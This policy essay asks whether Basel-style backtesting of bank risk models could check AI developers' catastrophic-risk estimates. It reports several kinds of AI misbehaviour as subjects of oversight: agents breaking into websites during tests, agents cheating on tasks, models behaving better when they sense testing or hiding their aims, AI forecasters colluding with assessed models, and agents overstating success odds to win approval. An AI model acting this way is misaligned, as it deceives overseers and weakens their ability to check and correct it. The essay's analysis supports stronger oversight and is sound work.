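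Another possibility is that regulators tolerated self-modelling where little money was at stake. In a comment published with the study by de Fontnouvelle and colleagues, Andrew Kuritzkes wrote that the expected charge for operational risk was more than five times the market-risk charge of the 1990s. But credit risk accounts for most of a bank's required capital, and the Committee let banks continue to use their own models for household loans.

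The rarity of the losses seems to be the best single explanation of the Committee's choices, partly because it made the other problems with the models so hard to fix. Lobbying does not fully explain the choices, since banks argued for their models of both trading and operational risk but kept only those for trading risk. Cost probably mattered to both sides, because supervisors had to review every bank's model and banks had to maintain them. The evidence for rarity is suggestive at most, because there are only a handful of kinds of risk to compare.

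### Stress tests as the substitute

Regulators still needed to prepare banks for rare disasters, and since the crisis they have relied heavily on stress tests. The regulator describes a severe recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and share prices, and works out how much capital each bank would have left. In the first large American exercise, in 2009, the Federal Reserve and other agencies tested 19 institutions and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. In 2020 the Federal Reserve began to set part of each large bank's capital requirement from its test result.

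A stress test avoids the thousand-year problem because it does not require an estimate of how likely the disaster is, which is sensible when there is so little evidence to base one on. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) reports that a typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, and that each crisis differs in its details from the last. The regulator also chooses the scenario, so a bank cannot lower its capital requirement by calling the disaster improbable.

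The drawback of stress tests is that they are hard to score. The chosen recession almost never happens as written, and if a bank fails in some other way, the regulator can say that the test was for something else. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the European test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October, after investors stopped lending to it. The test had measured whether Dexia's capital would survive a recession, not whether the bank could keep borrowing.

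## Could an AI developer's catastrophic-risk estimate be tested in the same way?

An AI catastrophe would resemble the once-in-a-thousand-years losses that banks' operational-risk models could not reliably estimate, so backtesting could not check a developer's estimate of its probability soon enough to be useful. Backtesting could check forecasts of smaller failures, which AI agents now produce often enough to count. Both uses require numerical estimates, and in late 2026 frontier developers mostly describe catastrophic risk in words.

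### What the law makes developers report

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

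Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing these risks and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition and similar duties. The governor signed the final text in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From 2028, a third law, in Illinois, will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have met its framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer could presumably pass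 with a risk assessment that was wrong by a factor of 100, as long as it had followed its own procedures.

None of the three laws requires developers to give a probability. California and New York forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer described its risk as "low", a supervisor would struggle to show that the description was false.

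Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. These reports will probably be too few to test a risk estimate, because the theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer can also count, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

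New York has the easiest route to requiring a numerical risk estimate from developers. A new office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will administer the RAISE Act, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the department may consider additional reporting requirements.

### Ratings without numbers

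The AI company Anthropic publishes detailed risk assessments, but it rates the risks in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published its first regular Risk Report in February 2026. METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed the section on AI that automates research and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating.

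In August Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) explains that the August report defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The August report then splits each risk into the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that gets past the safeguards. This formula requires three numbers, but the company describes them with terms such as "very unlikely", "low" and "somewhat likely". "Low" could mean 0.01% a year or 1%, so neither a catastrophe nor a decade without one would contradict it.

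Other companies' published frameworks are no more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against practice in other high-risk industries. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. Such ratings are especially hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without one company's model.

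### Proposals for a number

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed that developers state the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept. For example, a developer might say that its model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a certain number of percentage points. Because estimates of AI risk are "highly unreliable", they wanted these limits to inform decisions but not determine them. Developers would use the limits to help decide which model capabilities are too dangerous, and then test for those capabilities. Koessler and colleagues also saw that a limit on estimated risk gives a company a reason to produce artificially low estimates, the same problem that banks' capital rules had created.

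Other industries do have such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The British nuclear regulator considers it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year.

Engineers can support figures this small without waiting for accidents, because they can measure how often individual parts fail and combine the rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks do not divide into such parts. They propose that assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Bands reflect what is known more fairly than a single figure does, but they are even harder to refute. If a developer reports a risk between 0.1% and 1% a year, almost any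 record without a catastrophe would be consistent with that estimate.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, December 2025) outlined a system much like bank supervision. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set beforehand. The paper found that published estimates mostly measured what AI models can do, which is only one input to a risk estimate. Risk also depends on how likely someone is to attempt an attack and how well the target is defended.

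*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic problem, that nobody can list all the catastrophes to which a probability should apply. It suggests that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American terrorism insurance already does something similar. In 2024 insurers had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium over Atlanta on a particular Tuesday morning. The proposed exercise would produce estimates and show how much informed people disagree, but, as with the Basel Committee's 1994 test portfolio, agreement would not show that the estimates were right.

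### What the bank test relies on

| Ingredient | Bank trading book | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A dollar figure every day | A verbal rating, revised every few months |
| Outcome | Profit or loss the next day | Possibly none for decades, with disputes over the model's role |
| Trials | About 250 a year | One a year for each developer |
| Comparable firms | Dozens of banks with one definition of VaR | A handful of developers with different definitions |

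The missing forecast is the easiest problem to fix, since a regulator could require one. The forecast would have to specify the harm, the period and the models it covers, and the developer could not change these definitions afterwards. That rule matters because thezvi expects developers to modify or get around a threshold when a model crosses it but seems harmless.

The outcome a developer estimates is harder to define than a trading loss. If terrorists released a pathogen, investigators might take years to decide whether a model had "materially" contributed, as the state laws put it. Developers also replace their models several times a year. Anthropic's August report covered the models the company had in mid-July, including one more capable than any it had released, and did not estimate the risk from later ones. Even if no catastrophe occurred in any year, each year's record would cover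 different models.

### How little quiet years show

If a developer estimates a 0.1% chance that its systems will cause a catastrophe in a year, and the true figure is 1%, it has made the same error as a bank that mistakes its once-in-100-years loss for its once-in-1,000-years loss. Ten years of results would barely reveal this error. The table extends the calculation to several developers by counting developer-years, so ten developers produce ten developer-years a year.

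| Developer-years without a catastrophe | Chance if the true risk is 0.1% a year | Chance if the true risk is 1% a year | Time needed with ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 1 year |
| 50 | 95% | 61% | 5 years |
| 300 | 74% | 5% | 30 years |
| 3,000 | 5% | almost zero | 300 years |

Fifty developer-years without a catastrophe are likely whether a developer's annual risk is 0.1% or 1%. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible should still think there is a 39% chance that the risk is 1% after seeing that record.

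To support a claim of 0.1% annual risk with the usual 95% confidence, a supervisor needs about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or ln(0.05) / ln(0.999). If the risk were 0.1% or more, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in that many years would be at most 5%. This assumes that developers' risks are independent and never change. Developers use similar methods and may make the same mistakes, so fifty developer-years probably contain less information than the table implies.

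A catastrophe would be much more informative than a period without one, but the supervisor would get that information too late to prevent the harm. A catastrophe within the first ten developer-years would be almost ten times as likely if the annual risk per developer were 1% as if it were 0.1%.

### Failures that happen often enough

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, often fail in ways less serious than a catastrophe. thezvi reports that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and broke into real websites in three of them. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth such break-in by September.

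Three break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, which is enough to test a forecast. If a developer had predicted at most one break-in per million runs, the chance of seeing three or more would have been about one in 2,400, so the forecast was almost certainly wrong. A forecast of one in 100,000 would have been consistent with the result, since it gives a 17% chance of three or more. These figures treat the runs as independent, but agents that face the same test repeatedly may fail for the same reason.

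A count of incidents is less useful without the number of runs. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Those 19 cases would imply a much higher failure rate in 10,000 runs than in 100 million. The total also depends on what the company notices and chooses to publish, so a careful developer could look worse than a careless one.

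The security company Gray Swan avoids much of this problem by running its own tests. In early December it launched a public tracker of how often AI agents cheat on their tasks, with results from 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Every company's models face the same tests, and the tester can do as many runs as it can afford. However, tests differ from real use, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better.

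Forecasts of safeguard failures could also be tested. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers, programs that screen requests for dangerous content. A developer could forecast how many harmful requests will get past its classifiers, and an outside team could then send some and count how many do.

In 2026 Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, and downgraded its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It had found the break-ins only when it reviewed old records after similar trouble at OpenAI. A bank records its losses every day, but an AI failure is recorded only if someone looks for it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* adds that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute when it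 published its August ratings. A developer's clean record could therefore reflect good safeguards or poor monitoring.

### A forecast and an exception

Cheating in outside tests seems the best place to start, because the tester controls the number of runs and the search for failures. None of the laws or proposals above includes such a backtest, so this would be a new use of the bank method.

Before releasing a model, the developer would forecast that it will cheat in no more than 1% of runs on an outside tester's scenarios. Each run would correspond to a bank's trading day, and each run in which the model cheats would count as an exception. If the tester makes 250 runs, the Basel zones and their error rates apply unchanged.

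If the true rate were 4%, close to Gray Swan's figure for Claude Fable 5.2, the test would produce five or more exceptions 97% of the time and ten or more about 54% of the time. But if the true rate were 2%, twice the forecast, the result would still fall in the green zone 44% of the time. A bank's supervisor could do little about this except wait for more data, and 2,500 daily results would take ten years. The AI tester can make 2,500 runs instead. If it challenges the forecast whenever there are 35 or more exceptions, it will wrongly challenge an accurate forecast about 3% of the time and miss a true rate of 2% only about 1% of the time.

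More runs help only if they are different enough. Suppose a model always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others. Its cheating rate is 4%, but 2,500 runs would reveal little more than 25 would. Clustered exceptions weaken a bank's backtest in the same way. The developer could also bring the rate to zero by training the model on that one scenario. The tester would do better to keep writing new scenarios and keep them secret until the test.

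### Does a good record on small failures carry over?

A developer could predict cheating rates exactly and still be badly wrong about catastrophes. The bank record strongly supports this concern. Two banks with perfect records before the 2007 crisis did worst once it began, and operational-risk models that agreed on ordinary losses disagreed widely on extreme ones.

Small failures may also be a poor guide to catastrophic risk in AI because the two can have different causes. Many small failures seem to come from agents that pursue a task too eagerly, while a catastrophe might come from a model that hides its aims until it has something to gain. The August report treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as a separate risk, and thezvi points out that the context could be one where the model is confident nobody is testing it. Such a model would have very few small failures on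 record. Carpenter and colleagues warn more generally against inferring future risks only from past experience.

The objection is much stronger against a good record than against a bad one. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers have sound methods for estimating risk, and that these developers fail a test of small forecasts 10% of the time while the others fail it 50% of the time. After one pass, the chance that a developer's methods are sound rises from 50% to 64%. After one failure it falls to 17%, and after two it is below 4%. If the two kinds of developer failed equally often, the test would provide no evidence about their methods. Equal failure rates seem unlikely, though, when the small forecasts and the catastrophic-risk estimate depend on the same staff, monitoring and safeguards.

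Sometimes a small failure bears directly on the catastrophic estimate, because its probability is one of the inputs. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a serious attempt to misuse its model for a catastrophe at 10%, and the chance that such an attempt gets past its safeguards and succeeds at 1%. Its estimate is then 0.1% a year. Now suppose an ordinary safeguard test reveals that its classifiers have been ignoring a fifth of all traffic, and that an attempt there would succeed. The chance of success becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 1%, or about 21%, and the estimate rises to 2.1%. The test has shown, without a catastrophe happening, that the original estimate was about twenty times too low.

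Anthropic similarly cited the cybersecurity incidents as a reason to raise its misalignment rating. Because it had not given a number, outsiders could not judge whether it had raised the rating enough.

### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on probabilities of AI catastrophe. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, deals mainly with human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability from similar past events, as car insurers do, or from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Neither exists for extinction by AI, they say, so the estimates are personal judgements, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

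In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. Participants discussed their forecasts for months and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

They add that no track record could show who was right. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, their forecasts differ on only 1% of events, and by very little. Using the logarithmic score, a standard scoring rule, a judge would need something like a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart confidently.

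That number depends heavily on the choice of events. In 1,000 trials of events with a true probability of 0.1%, a judge would expect one occurrence, compared with ten if the probability were 1%, and could nearly always tell the two forecasters apart. The difficulty is therefore a shortage of similar rare events. Agent runs can provide thousands of them, but nobody can collect a record of human extinctions, so the essay's conclusion still holds for extinction, the risk it was written about.

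This argument applies less fully to the harms in the state laws. A cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage has precedents, and some of the steps towards one are common. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who forecast extinction overestimate it, partly because the field attracts those who already fear it. But a developer that wants to release a product has an incentive to underestimate the risk, as Koessler and colleagues recognised.

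Uncertainty does not favour inaction either. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but a reader commented under their essay that anyone who finds the forecasts so unreliable should be equally unsure of this claim. The reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

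Verbal ratings do not solve the problem the essay describes. The essay cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who bewildered experts by treating a 15% chance of doom as optimistic. This is better evidence for stating numbers than for the essay's conclusion that they mislead people, because nobody would have noticed the disagreement if Khan had said only that the risk was "low".

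Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of more ordinary developments, where a forecaster can build a record, and they accept that risk forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. Tests of cheating rates and safeguard failures fit that position. A regulator could use them to reject a developer's forecasting methods if they repeatedly fail, without treating a pass as proof that the developer's catastrophic-risk estimate is right.

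## What should an AI rule copy from Basel, and what should it change?

An AI rule could copy most of Basel's method for checking forecasts, but it would need a different penalty. Under Basel, banks with bad forecasting records must hold more capital, and AI developers hold no capital against catastrophes. No regulator scores developers' forecasts yet, so the AI versions of Basel's features are conjecture, except where a named source has proposed them.

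The most prominent proposal in late 2026 is an outline for American legislation by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the whole industry. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), developers would assess the risk whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Stanton mentions no duty to state a probability, so these assessments might be as hard to test as today's verbal ratings.

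### Defining and explaining a miss

Basel gave every bank the same definition of the forecast but only a loose definition of the result to compare it with, and most banks compared their value-at-risk forecasts with profits that included fees. An AI rule should define both precisely and have someone other than the developer record the results.

Legislators have so far defined only catastrophic harm. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would let the government block a model only if it threatened harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Such events are too rare to score risk estimates against, so a regulator would need equally firm definitions of small failures.

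The economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that every forecast specify the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the places and people it covers, and the model's causal role. For a small failure, a developer might forecast that its model will break into a computer without permission in no more than 25 of the 2,500 runs an outside tester conducts in the month before release. The model's causal role is easy to establish in this case because the transcripts record everything the model did.

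A bank in the yellow zone has to explain every exception, but it supplies most of the evidence and can often blame the market. An AI failure is easier to investigate because the tester can rerun the scenario, whereas a bank can't rerun a trading day. If the developer blames bad luck, the tester can run the scenario 1,000 times and see how often the failure returns. Embedded evaluators, who under Amodei's outline would have "roughly employee-like access", could also check whether the developer's staff had seen the failure before they made the forecast.

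### Who has to prove what

Under Basel, the burden of proof shifts to the bank as exceptions mount, whereas current AI proposals keep it on the same party throughout. In Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators would report a dangerous model to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release. OpenAI's leaders instead wrote in a blog post that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold (Deutscher 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*).

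The number of exceptions could decide which of these approaches applies. If a developer had up to four exceptions in 250 runs, the government would have to make its case to the judge. With five to nine, the developer would have to explain them before release, and with ten or more the release would stop unless the developer could justify it. The judge could start from that count instead of weighing experts' opinions about a catastrophe that has never happened.

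However, the count measures only whether the forecast was right. A developer that accurately predicts that its model will cheat in 30% of runs has a perfect record, even though the model behaves badly. Basel requires a bank with a higher VaR to hold more capital, even if its forecasts are accurate. An AI rule similarly needs a limit on the failure rate itself.

### Testing the parts, and falling back on fixed limits

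Basel now tests each trading desk as well as the whole bank. A developer could make separate forecasts for biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and for each safeguard, since a catastrophic-risk estimate depends on all of them. But more tests bring more false alarms. If a developer's forecasts are accurate in all three areas and the tester makes 250 runs in each, there is a 29% chance that at least one area will have five or more exceptions. The tester can reduce that chance by making more runs.

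Developers can also get around separate limits by combining models. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats regulation as a set of licences with a market entry fee, and studies which requirements such licences can enforce. A requirement cannot be enforced if a mixture of non-compliant models can satisfy it. Suppose the failure rate must stay below 1% in both biology and cybersecurity. One model fails in 0% of biology runs and 1.8% of cybersecurity runs, and another does the reverse. A product that sends half its requests to each model fails 0.9% of the time in both areas, so it passes although neither model would. A tester who knows which model handled each request can avoid this problem.

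A trading desk that fails its tests has to use the regulator's formula. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five similarly combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. AI has no standard formula, but a regulator could set fixed limits instead. A developer that lost the right to rely on its own estimates might have to restrict a model to vetted customers, or stop using it to build the next model.

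These limits would have to exist before any developer failed, or the threat to impose them would not be credible. They should also be strict enough that developers don't choose them voluntarily. Many banks have chosen the standardised approach, and their forecasts then stop affecting their capital. An AI rule could preserve the record of forecasts by requiring them from every developer, including those under fixed limits.

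### What would a multiplier act on?

Capital covers a bank's losses and makes risk expensive. A former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI proposed in 2026 that AI developers hold capital as a share of their revenue from selling model output. The illustrative rates ran from 1–3% for narrow systems with mostly verified outputs to 20–35% or more for highly capable models that nobody can verify. At the top rates, a developer with $40 billion of such revenue would have to hold $8 billion to $14 billion or more. Basel's largest add-on, a third, would raise the lower figure to about $10.7 billion.

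A reader replied that banks hold capital because they pose direct financial risks, while the main fears about AI concern extinction and people's livelihoods. The former trader agreed that those harms matter more, but thought money was probably the only penalty policymakers could use. The reader's objection defeats only part of the proposal, because a reserve could not compensate anyone for an extinction but could still make a risky model less profitable. A reserve of $8 billion would also cover eight times the damage from a cyberattack at the threshold in the state laws.

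The proposal's larger weakness is that it bases the reserve on revenue. A model that a developer uses only internally earns no revenue, so it would need no reserve, even though it may be the developer's most capable and dangerous model.

Wider safety margins are closer to what Basel's multiplier does. Suppose the regulator allows a failure rate of 1% and multiplies the failure rate of a developer's model by 1.5 before comparing it with the limit. A model with a rate of 0.6% counts as 0.9% and passes. If a bad record raises the developer's multiplier to 2, the same model counts as 1.2% and fails. The multiplier should apply to the rate the tester measured. If it applied to the developer's forecast, a lower forecast would reduce the penalty, as a lower VaR does for a bank.

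A delay also avoids that flaw, because its length need not depend on the forecast. If the normal wait before release is 60 days, Basel's largest add-on would make it 80. For a model that would earn $20 million a day, the extra wait would cost $400 million. Developers already impose some delays on themselves. Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones, and has put off training its next model from November to January, according to Stanton. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. A rule would have to delay internal use as well as release, or the developer could keep using the riskiest model while it waited. The delay reduces risk only if the developer uses the time to fix something.

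Extra scrutiny from outside evaluators is the cheapest response to a bad record, and it directly reduces the developer's information advantage. The Massachusetts Senate has voted to require outside testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill has no such rule, and the bill will lapse unless the chambers agree by 5 January, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as payment did not affect the evaluators' independence. Hellwig compares bank supervisors to accountants who are afraid of losing a client, and the comparison applies more strongly to evaluators paid by the developers they assess.

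Delay seems the best substitute for Basel's automatic capital penalty, with evaluators finding out what went wrong. A reserve makes more sense as a way to pay for harm that money can repair.

### Failures that could carry over

Each of Basel's main failures has a plausible AI counterpart, though the evidence for them varies.

| What went wrong at banks | AI counterpart | Evidence for the AI version |
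|---|---|---|
| The penalty stopped growing at ten exceptions | A maximum fine or delay | Arithmetic, if the rule sets a maximum |
| Banks with less equity had more exceptions | A developer that is short of cash or losing a race forecasts too few failures | Conjecture, since developers publish no numerical forecasts to check |
| Fees hid trading losses | Easy or unmonitored runs hide failures | Developers have missed failures; deliberate dilution is conjecture |
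| Supervisors eased penalties in March 2020 | A government waives the rule in an emergency, or to keep up with a rival country | Conjecture |

A wait that lasts until the model passes a new test would have no maximum length, but a bad model could pass by luck if it is tested repeatedly. A model that fails twice as often as forecast has an 82% chance of landing in the green zone at least once in three attempts of 250 runs each. The tester should therefore combine the runs from all attempts or make each new test longer.

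Competitive and financial pressure is harder to correct for. Amodei, whose company would be subject to the rule, wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution, because one defector is enough to put the public at risk. A regulator with several years of numerical forecasts could look for the pattern Begley and colleagues found at banks by checking whether a developer's misses increase when it runs low on cash or after a rival's release.

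A developer can dilute the test by adding easy runs. If a model cheats in 4% of 250 hard runs, it has about ten exceptions. Adding 750 trivial runs in which it never cheats lowers its cheating rate to 1%. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) analyses a version of this problem in which a company declares the mix of situations where it uses an AI system, and an auditor draws test cases from that mix. The company can lower its measured failure rate by overstating the share of easy situations. The paper proposes comparing the declaration with records of actual use and fining the company for any difference.

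No finite fine makes exact honesty the best choice, because the gain from a small lie is proportional to the size of the lie, while the fine grows with the square of that size. The fine does limit how much failure a false declaration can hide, and in the general case quadrupling the fine halves that limit. A regulator can decide how much hidden failure to tolerate and set the fine accordingly.

If a government wanted to suspend the rule, it could follow the better model of the British and European Central Bank measures of 2020, shortening the delay but still counting the misses. The most likely argument for a suspension is rivalry with China. Amodei already says that a rule on the industry's pace has to be balanced against making sure that democracies build the technology, and he wants strict export controls so that slower American development does not let China catch up.

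### Can a regulator pay for honesty?

A scoring rule that rewards the truthful forecast works only if the forecaster cares about nothing but the score, and a developer also wants permission to release its model. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study what happens when the same report determines both the score and the permission. Their main example is an AI agent that asks to act without human review, but they say the same structure appears with credit rating agencies and auditors.

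The agent knows the true probability that its action will succeed, and reports a probability that may differ. With a quadratic score, it chooses the report that maximises

γ × (chance of approval) − β × (report − truth)²

where γ is the value of approval to the agent and β is the weight of accuracy. In their running example, the overseer wants to approve agents whose chance of success is at least 40%, and γ/β is 0.09. The agent will therefore overstate its chances by up to 30 percentage points to win approval, since 0.3² is 0.09. If the overseer approves reports of 40% or more, every agent with a true chance of at least 10% gets through.

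The solution is to approve only reports of 70% or more. An agent with a true chance below 40% would have to exaggerate too much to reach 70%, so it reports honestly and the overseer rejects it. Agents between 40% and 70% all report exactly 70% and are approved, so the cut-off sorts every agent correctly even though these agents exaggerate.

The overseer could also replace the sharp cut-off with a gradual one, approving no reports below 55%, all reports above 70%, and a steadily rising share in between. This sorts the agents equally well, because the chance of approval rises steeply enough that every agent above 40% gains by exaggerating. With a somewhat gentler slope, some agents just above 40% exaggerate too little to be sure of approval, and the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness.

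Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no rule of this kind can both sort agents perfectly and get truthful reports. If the chance of approval rose in a straight line from 0% to 100% with the report, most agents in the example would overstate by the same 4.5 points. A reader could subtract those points, but the overseer would approve many of the wrong agents. With the cut-off, nobody can tell an agent whose true figure is 45% from one whose true figure is 65%.

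This matters less to a regulator who only has to say yes or no than to anyone who uses the number itself. Lovén and Tarkoma list capital charges among the uses in which the regulator has to correct the report, because an error in the reported number makes the charge wrong. A published estimate of AI risk would also need correcting if insurers or other governments relied on it.

The proof assumes that the agent knows the true probability, that the overseer knows γ/β, and that they deal with each other only once. Lovén and Tarkoma think repeated dealings, in which the overseer could later withdraw permission, might partly restore honesty, but they leave this open. Basel's threat to withdraw approval of a bank's model works the same way.

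The cut-off also works only if approval is not worth too much compared with accuracy, and this condition can't realistically be met for catastrophes. If the regulator wants to approve only models with at most a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a borderline developer that claims to be perfectly safe loses at most β × 0.001², or a millionth of β. For approval worth $1 billion, β would have to be at least $1,000 trillion, several times the world's annual output. The logarithmic score removes this limit on the loss in theory, but a developer that lied would still have to owe about $1 trillion more after a catastrophe than an honest one, which no developer could pay.

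For failures that happen often, the regulator can avoid the problem by basing approval on the failure rate the tester measures. The developer's forecast would then affect only how much the regulator trusts the developer's methods.

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that a scoring rule that rewards honesty from people who are indifferent to risk may not do so for others. Suppose a forecaster earns 100 × (1 − squared error) and believes an event has a 25% chance. An honest report pays 43.75 if the event happens and 93.75 if it doesn't, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% pays 75 either way, which a cautious forecaster might prefer. For rare disasters, this caution would push estimates up, against the pressure to understate them. A regulator could correct the payments if it knew the forecaster's attitude to risk, but it usually wouldn't know.

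### Leaving the forecast to someone else

Abaluck's proposal would remove the developer's control over the forecast. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI models with read-only access to each developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would forecast the probability of specific disasters over periods of one month to a year if the developer carried on as planned. A high enough probability would trigger oversight, most naturally a pause in frontier development until the forecasts fell.

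The regulator would first have to validate the forecasters on events that happen often, such as model releases, benchmark results and security incidents short of disaster. Abaluck compared past forecasts on ForecastBench, a public test, and found that the best AI models were about as accurate as the median member of the public but still less accurate than superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records. Superforecasters would therefore supplement the models until the models caught up.

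Abaluck's order of steps improves on Basel, which let banks' models set capital once supervisors approved them and checked their predictions later. It also removes the direct incentive to under-report. But developers could still hide information from the forecasters, so Abaluck proposes escalating penalties, up to loss of permission to train models and criminal liability. An AI forecaster might also collude with the models it assesses, so the agency would use forecasting models from several sources and not tell developers which ones.

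The trigger would distort the forecasters' record. If a forecast of a 5% chance of disaster leads to a pause, nobody finds out what would have happened without it. Only forecasts low enough to let a developer continue could be checked against outcomes, so the record could reveal disasters that forecasters missed but not pauses they recommended needlessly. The regulator would need to score forecasters mainly on events that a pause does not prevent. Even then, as the banks' record suggests, forecasters who do well on common events might not do well on catastrophes.

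### Where the analogy is weakest

AI systems change much faster than the banks' models did. New tests before each release partly solve this, but if the next model is much more capable, its predecessor's record may be as poor a guide to it as the calm years before 2007 were to the crisis.

Outsiders would also bear most of the harm from an AI catastrophe. A bank's shareholders take its first losses, but a developer could pay for almost none of the harm from a pandemic that killed millions. Abaluck gives this as the reason outsiders have to regulate. It is also a strong reason to test developers' estimates instead of trusting them.

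With only a few frontier developers, it is hard to learn from comparing them. Begley and colleagues needed 16 banks and 12 years of data to find the link between weak finances and exceptions. A regulator might also hesitate to stop one of so few developers if the government relied on its models. But the regulator could place evaluators inside every developer, which would be much harder with hundreds of banks.

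The most serious objection is that AI has no history of industry-wide losses. Supervisors can check Basel's numbers against past market crashes, but for AI a 1% limit on cheating or a 60-day wait would be a guess. A regulator could start by collecting forecasts and counting misses for a few years without penalties, as American regulators have proposed for the attribution test. This would show which failure rates are normal, and how well developers predict them, before anyone had a financial reason to distort the figures.
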